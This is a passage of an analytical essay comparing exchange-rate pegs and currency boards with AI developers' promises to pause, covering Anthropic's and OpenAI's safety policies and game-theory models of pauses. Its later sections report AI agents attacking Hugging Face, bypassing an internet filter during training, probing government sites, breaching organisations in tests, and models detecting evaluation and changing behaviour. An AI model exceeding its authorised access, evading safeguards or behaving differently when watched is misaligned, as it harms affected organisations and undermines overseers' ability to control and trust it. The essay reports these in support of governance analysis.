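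Most of the 28 had a particular reason to stay pegged. Thirteen share the CFA franc, which is pegged to the euro. Five are Gulf oil exporters, which earn dollars anyway, and four border South Africa or India and peg to that neighbour's currency. So Obstfeld and Rogoff's reservation about oil states and dependent economies still partly holds. Long pegs are common, but mostly in places where an independent currency would bring little benefit.

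Countries whose pegs break also tend to peg again soon. Just over half of all floats lasted less than three years, and more than a third lasted only one. Many of these one-year floats were devaluations, after which the government held the new rate. The longer a country had been pegged, the sooner it usually returned to a peg.

### Whether currency boards do better

Ghosh, Anne-Marie Gulde and Holger Wolf analysed more than 25 years of data on IMF member countries and found that currency boards have lower inflation than other pegs. An IMF (1998) article on their results put the difference at about 3.5 percentage points a year and attributed it to confidence. People who trust a currency are willing to hold more of it, so the money supply can grow faster without pushing up prices.

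The evidence on growth is weaker, and later claims were more modest. Ghosh reported in 1998 that countries with boards had also grown faster. After Argentina's collapse, Wolf, Ghosh and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Currency Boards in Retrospect and Prospect* that boards did not seem to slow growth or make crises much more likely. The boards in Estonia and Lithuania then survived the deep slump of 2009.

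Countries that choose boards also differ from others beforehand. Argentina, Bulgaria and Estonia all adopted theirs after very high inflation. Inflation that high usually falls under any serious reform, and an economy recovering from a collapse usually grows. Ghosh and his colleagues made a statistical correction for this, but it relies on comparison countries, few of which had been through anything similar. The finding on inflation probably holds, because the comparison is with other pegs and the gap is large. But the 3.5 points may partly reflect how determined these governments were to end inflation.

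There have been too few currency boards to estimate a reliable survival rate. The IMF listed 12 in April 2025, but six of those are Caribbean islands that share one currency, and Bulgaria has since joined the euro, which leaves six separate boards if the islands count as one. Among the boards set up in the 1990s that have since ended, Argentina's collapsed, while Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria kept theirs until they adopted the euro at the promised rate.

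### The forecast that the middle would disappear

Currency boards attracted so much attention partly because many economists in the 1990s expected ordinary pegs to die out. Ghosh wrote in 1998 that it had become fashionable to argue that only extreme arrangements could last. Bleaney (2017) traces this pessimism to the decade's high-profile currency crises. These economists reasoned that money now crossed borders so fast that any peg a government could easily adjust would invite attack. Countries would therefore have to choose between floating freely and making a commitment that was very hard to undo.

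The IMF's table has 195 entries, counting some territories, such as Hong Kong, separately from their countries.

| Arrangement in April 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Another country's currency as legal tender | 15 |
| Currency board | 12 |
| Conventional peg | 41 |
| Stabilised arrangement, in which the rate stays steady in practice | 25 |
| Crawling peg, which moves in small regular steps, or something close to it | 28 |
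| Peg within a wider band | 1 |
| Other managed arrangements | 12 |
| Floating | 29 |
| Free floating, including the 20 members of the euro area | 32 |

Hard pegs and free floats, the two extremes, make up 59 entries, or 30%. The types of peg in between make up 95, nearly half, so the forecast that countries would settle at either extreme was wrong. Klein and Shambaugh had already noticed that countries often moved from pegging to floating and back.

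The forecast did better in one respect, because 50 of those 95 entries are stabilised or "crawl-like" arrangements, labels that describe how a currency behaves and don't require a government promise. A government that keeps its exchange rate steady without a public promise can change it with less embarrassment, but it should also gain less of the credibility that Giavazzi and Pagano thought a peg could provide.

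### Who loses office

Losing office is the most easily counted consequence for leaders who break a peg. Richard Cooper began this research in 1971 with *Currency Devaluation in Developing Countries*. Woo (1988), in *Devaluation and Domestic Politics in Developing Countries*, summarized the historical record as showing that a devaluation doubles the chance that the ruling group is replaced and triples the chance that the finance minister is removed. The finance minister's risk probably rises more because a leader can sack the minister and stay in office, as John Major did after Black Wednesday.

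In *Contractionary Currency Crashes in Developing Countries* (2005), the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel reported that a political leader is almost twice as likely to lose office in the six months after a currency crash as at other times, whether or not the country is in an IMF programme. His sample had 188 crashes in 103 developing countries between 1971 and 2003.

The gap narrows over a full year. An earlier draft by Frankel reported that the leader changed within twelve months after 29% of crashes, against 20.2% otherwise. For 188 crashes, that means about 55 changes of leader instead of the usual 38. So perhaps 17 leaders lost a job they would otherwise have kept for the year, and some of the others may only have lost it sooner. The size of the six-month gap is also uncertain, since the share of leaders losing office in that time was 22.8% in the draft but is 19.1% in the printed version.

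Some of these leaders would have fallen anyway. Recessions, riots and lost elections can bring down both a currency and a government, so a simple comparison overstates the devaluation's role. But devaluations do give voters reasons to be angry. Frankel argued in *Elections and devaluations* (World Commerce Review, 2024) that they raise the price of imports and, in poorer countries, often shrink the economy because firms and households owe dollars. By contrast, the textbook account is that a cheaper currency raises output by helping exporters. In 2005, Frankel thought the devaluations of the 1990s crises were a likelier cause of the lost output than high interest rates.

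How much an economy loses when it leaves a peg depends heavily on whether its borrowers owe foreign currency. Argentina, where borrowers owed dollars, fell into a much deeper slump when it left its peg than Britain, where households owed pounds and the economy soon recovered. If growth usually slows at first and picks up later, as Forbes found, a leader who faces an election in the first year gets blamed for the slowdown, and a successor may get credit for the recovery.

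### Whether leaders put it off

Governments have more choice about whether to devalue than the size of the currency market suggests. Sattler and Walter (2010) studied 191 currency crises and found that only about half of speculative attacks ended in a devaluation. Political conditions helped explain which attacks did, even after controlling for economic factors.

Those odds give a leader a reason to wait. Suppose devaluing today carries a 29% chance of losing office within the year, while a successful defence keeps the risk at 20%. If half of defences succeed, waiting is safer unless a failed defence raises the risk above 38%. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different sets of crises. It also leaves out the extra months in office a leader gains by waiting, even if the defence fails.

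In *Explaining the Duration of Exchange-Rate Pegs* (1994), Klein and Marion studied pegs in sixteen Latin American countries and Jamaica from 1957 to 1991. The chance that a peg would end depended on how expensive the country's goods had become, how open it was to trade, and whether its leader had changed, by election or by force. New leaders can blame the devaluation on their predecessors. Frankel argued that governments therefore have a reason to save reserves early in a term and spend them supporting the currency as the next election approaches. His recent examples of devaluations that followed elections include Nigeria, Turkey, Egypt and Argentina. He chose them to illustrate the point, so they cannot show how common such devaluations are.

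Argentina devalued in December 2023, the month Javier Milei became president, and the IMF dates its crawling peg from then. Ethiopia stopped fixing the birr's exchange rate in July 2024, when the IMF moved it to the "other managed" group. Nicaragua tightened its peg in January 2024, going from a crawling peg in the IMF's 2023 table to a steady rate against the dollar in the 2025 table.

Some governments devalue before anyone forces them to. Indonesia devalued by 50% in November 1978, when observers saw no balance of payments crisis coming. Woo argues that the government wanted to move income to the countryside and the outer islands, where farmers grew crops for export. A leader who depends on the people who gain from a devaluation has less to fear from it.

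### Whether waiting makes the break worse

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that floating rates would adjust smoothly, while pegs would let pressure build until the rate moved in a large jump. Klein and Shambaugh found no sign of this on average. They looked at the 5% of country-years with the most extreme exchange rate movements. These movements followed 5.9% of the years in which a currency floated and 4.0% of the years in which it was pegged.

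Old pegs are less likely to break than younger ones, but they do more damage to the exchange rate when they do. In 54% of cases where a peg more than five years old ended, the following year was among the most turbulent 5% for exchange rates. The share was much smaller for younger pegs.

Thirteen countries devalued the CFA franc together in January 1994, after decades at the same rate. Each counts as a separate break, so this one decision probably accounts for a good part of that figure. A peg's age is also a poor measure of delay, because a long-lived peg may have been calm for most of its life. A government that holds on through small shocks will give up only after a large one, so its exit would look violent even if it had left at the first sensible moment.

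According to Frankel, governments that put off a devaluation tend to switch to short-term dollar borrowing, which makes the eventual devaluation costlier. He advised them to adjust promptly instead. Mexico switched to such borrowing in 1994, and Argentina's public debt rose sharply during its last year on the peg. In both cases, the delay left more people and institutions exposed to the devaluation.

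Half of the governments that resist an attack keep their pegs, so if all of them had followed advice to devalue early, some would have given up pegs that survived. Their success depends largely on how soon they must repay what they borrow to hold out. Mexico had to keep finding buyers for its short-term bonds at auction, while Latvia in 2009 was drawing on loans from the IMF and other governments, which it did not have to repay for years.

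## AI developers' promises to pause, compared with pegs

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have also made promises that will be expensive to keep. A pause promise is an AI developer's commitment to stop training new models or releasing them to users if its models reach a danger threshold before it has adequate safeguards.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known pause promise in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic 2023). Anthropic's own models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed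 to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its safeguards. It called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's interest in such policies.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and whenever their effective computing power had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from real danger. If a test gave the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the result. It could resume once it had the safeguards, or if it decided the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, much as a central bank keeps reserves.

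The policy had an escape clause. If a rogue state, for example, were developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them, and according to a footnote, the danger of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk. The board of directors could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, as long as Anthropic published the change first.

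### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the company's promise to delay depend on its competitors. The promise covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

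Anthropic did not promise to delay if it was level with a competitor whose safeguards were weak. A pause would hurt it most in that situation, which it thought likely enough to prepare for. In April it clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

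In a post published with version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had given unclear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

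Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

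GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause without lowering any existing safeguard. France similarly accepted a wider band for the franc in August 1993 but kept its policy. We can't tell from a weaker promise how the promiser will behave, but other people have less to rely on.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" level of danger, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

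### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did. Some of them now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Thezvi asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

Anthropic's policy included an amendment procedure from the beginning, as its defenders can point out, but critics can point to what the company's staff told people. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter wrote that employees had invited them to hold Anthropic to the policy and had said more than a dozen times that it bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses was bound when he sailed past the Sirens. Semafor reported that a board member wrote after the change that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

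British ministers created the same confusion in 1992 by ruling out a realignment that the ERM's rules allowed. Anthropic followed its written procedure, but the critics are right that its staff had given them reason to expect a firmer commitment.

Anthropic changed its promise to pause before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise. Governments can seldom do this with a peg, because any hint of a change can start a run on the currency. Anthropic could explain its doubts at length in public, and nobody could immediately profit by acting on them.

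### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of that revision, Anthropic and OpenAI had each stopped some of their work. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

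On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical danger threshold for hacking ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI classed the model as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

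Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the breaches happened during badly configured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability. It had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

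On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter that restricted its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), linked the pause to incidents that summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had more safeguards.

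Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's policy did not require its pause, because version 3.4 obliges it to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. OpenAI's framework came closest to requiring one in early August, when the company suspected that Astra was at the Critical level and therefore needed safeguards during development. The two-week pause and the September pause followed incidents, whereas the framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, reportedly because of how it behaved in tests, which looks like ordinary caution about a product that did not work as intended.

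These episodes are evidence against the claim that competition always prevents developers from pausing, but they are weaker evidence that a developer would keep to a long pause. The pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks and covered only part of the work, and all of them came after something had gone wrong. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company has reason to fear how customers, regulators and insurers will react, so stopping for two weeks may be in its interest even if it never promised to.

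### Keeping cost, exit cost and the lead over rivals

Gan (2026) compares AI pauses with arms control and environmental treaties. The analogy with currency pegs instead starts from Obstfeld's condition that a government keeps its peg only while it loses less by defending it than by abandoning it.

The cost of keeping a promise to pause includes delayed products, idle equipment and staff who leave, and it grows whenever a rival improves its models. Long contracts for computing power add to this cost. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it under commitments that run for years. Such contracts give a developer a reason to break its promise, whereas Argentina's dollar debts gave its government a reason to keep the peg, because they made leaving it ruinous.

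An AI developer that abandons a promise to pause mostly loses reputation with staff, customers and governments. That loss has been small enough for Anthropic to drop its central pledge in a blog post.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two costs interact. Suppose a pause costs a developer 1 a month if its rivals also pause and 4 a month if they don't, and breaking the promise has a one-time cost of 6.

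| Length of pause | Cost if rivals also pause | Cost if rivals keep going | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 4 | Keeps the promise either way |
| 3 months | 3 | 12 | Keeps it only if rivals pause |
| 12 months | 12 | 48 | Breaks it either way |

The first row fits the summer of 2026. In the second row, expectations decide the outcome, as in Obstfeld's middle range. If every developer expects the others to race, they all race, which makes their expectations correct.

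*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each develop at full speed or at a slower pace g, and that see what the other did only after a delay. Both firms racing is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone. Both going slowly can also be an equilibrium if each would respond to a discovered breach by racing. But no threat can hold them to the slower pace if the effective risk of catastrophe is lower than the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. That loss is (1 − g)(α − β), where α − β is the growth rate of a racing firm's value. A firm whose value would grow by 40% a year at full speed and 20% at half speed gives up 20 points, so the effective risk must be at least 20% a year for both firms for a slowdown to hold.

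A lead over rivals acts somewhat like foreign reserves, because a developer that is six months ahead can pause for a while and still be first. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy relies on this. It commits the company, when it is ahead, to pause until its lead is no longer significant, much as a central bank might promise to defend its currency until its reserves run low.

Latvia held its peg with foreign loans, but an AI developer that has fallen behind cannot borrow a lead. Sweden's reserves grew again after the crisis of September 1992, but a developer's lead may not recover after a pause. If it loses two months of its lead in one pause, it starts the next with less. Masson and Drazen made a similar argument about France's defence of the franc. OpenAI's pauses in August and September are good evidence that it is willing to pause, but each pause makes the next one harder to sustain.

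### Why a pause gets harder to hold

An agreement to pause can weaken even if nobody breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other in AI. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries. Those discoveries supply 81% of its progress at first, but there is less left to learn from them as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

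In the simplest version of the model, catching up takes

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month, and u is how many times faster the follower advances by borrowing than by its own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13% and u at 3.9, T is about 12 months.

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing computer chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that secretly resumes work after a year has four times as much as at the start and catches up sooner. The leader needs to discover the breach and restart before then, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time it has to respond.

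Inspections can deter countries from breaking a mutual pause, but they reduce its value. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country before subtracting the burden of inspections, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side discovers too late is worth 3.2. At the start, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat would expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, and gain nothing. As the time to respond shrinks, it takes more inspections to keep that chance at 32%.

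| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement lasts until month 18.9, after which inspections cost so much that both countries would rather race. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can never start. The agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it.

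Gan chose the example's values without evidence to guide them, so the dates illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The dates also depend on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. When Gan replaced the chosen risks with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, the agreement could begin only after six months and ended after about ten.

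The model describes countries, but it suggests that a pause between companies would be even harder. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to start at the assumed cost of inspections. The leading AI companies are probably more like that pair than like Gan's original leader and follower.

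The leader in this model is like a central bank whose reserves stay constant while the amount of hot money that could attack its peg keeps growing. The peg weakens without any change in the published reserve figure. In Krugman's 1979 model, traders who foresee a collapse bring it forward. Similarly, two countries that know their agreement will fail after month 18.9 might see less reason to honour it in month 12. Gan's game leaves this out because it treats each review date separately. Gan thinks repeated renewals could also help, because countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating.

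### Slowing down together

If pausing is hard for a company because its rivals keep advancing, a shared slowdown should make it easier for everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

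The Bundesbank's commitment to support other currencies in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had an exception. A 1978 letter from its president, Otmar Emminger, set out its right to stop intervening if doing so threatened German price stability. In September 1992 the Bundesbank used this exception to stop supporting the lira, then supported the franc later that month. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar exceptions in their safety policies, which allow them to relax their commitments if rivals proceed without comparable safeguards. They published these exceptions in advance, whereas Emminger's letter was secret. In both cases, a participant is most likely to lose the others' support when it needs that support most.

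Helping another party keep its commitment also requires a greater sacrifice in AI. The Bundesbank could create the marks it lent to defend other countries' pegs, and the risk of inflation in Germany became serious only when the amounts were very large. A developer that supports a rival's pause gives up its own progress from the first day.

The reward for being first may be large as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain, and each company ignores the danger its research creates for the others. In this model, that neglect and impatience explain only part of the companies' speed, and the rest comes from competition for a commercial prize. If each company published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would choose together, because nobody could pull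 ahead and each would bear all the risk its research added.

In this model, an agreement on controls and auditors would not slow companies as long as each can still choose how much of its computing power goes into research. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is such an agreement. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

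Evaluators can still help by exposing breaches sooner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms can keep to a slower pace under a wider range of conditions when an outside body tracks unreleased models, because a firm that cheats then gains less before its rival responds. ERM members never needed such a body because every currency dealer could see the exchange rate.

An agreement between American companies does not bind their foreign competitors. In Gan's scenario, if the companies had no foreign rival, they would do best by agreeing to put only 0.06% of their computing power into research. With a rival, the same agreement would let the follower country overtake them after about 13.6 months. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only so far while they feel a need to stay ahead of China, and that the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely.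 The paper responds that rivals have accepted inspection before, when the United States and the Soviet Union opened their missile sites to each other in 1987.

### Where the comparison fails

Markets test a peg every day and anyone can see when it breaks, but nobody can test a pause promise until a model reaches the threshold, and the developer decides whether it has. Anthropic has revised its thresholds and standards several times. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for self-copying models into a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests. In May 2025, when it first applied its level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it decided that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools had greatly sped up the work but other factors kept overall progress steady.

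Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes may be good, but Lamont had no comparable option, because he could not redefine the mark to keep the pound above its floor. Measurements of AI models are also less reliable than an exchange rate. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the currency options that Jermann and colleagues used to estimate how far traders trusted Hong Kong's peg.

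Pause promises also have no equivalent of the speculators who profit when a peg breaks. An AI company's rivals gain ground while it pauses, so they have no reason to want the pause to end. Their ordinary work puts pressure on the promise as a side effect, and this pressure builds over months, whereas a central bank can lose its reserves in a single afternoon. Pause promises are therefore more likely to weaken through revisions like that of February 2026, made before any threshold requires a pause, than to collapse in public.

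The law gives AI developers' promises to pause little support. Ending a currency board usually takes a vote in the legislature, whereas Anthropic's directors can rewrite its policy themselves. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These requirements leave much of the content to the companies. Rost examined six arrangements for governing AI and thought voluntary commitments had the weakest design, although they are what governs the most capable systems.

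The last difference is who bears the consequences. Britain's exit from the ERM mostly affected British people, most of whom were better off with lower interest rates. A government weighing the cost of keeping a peg against the cost of leaving it is at least counting effects on its own voters. A developer that breaks a pause promise keeps the revenue, while the added danger falls largely on people who have no dealings with it. Comparing the costs of keeping and breaking a promise can therefore help predict when a developer will break it, but is a poor guide to whether it should. Anthropic's reply is that pausing alone might make outsiders less safe by giving the lead to less careful companies. That depends on how much safer the world is with Anthropic in the lead, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.
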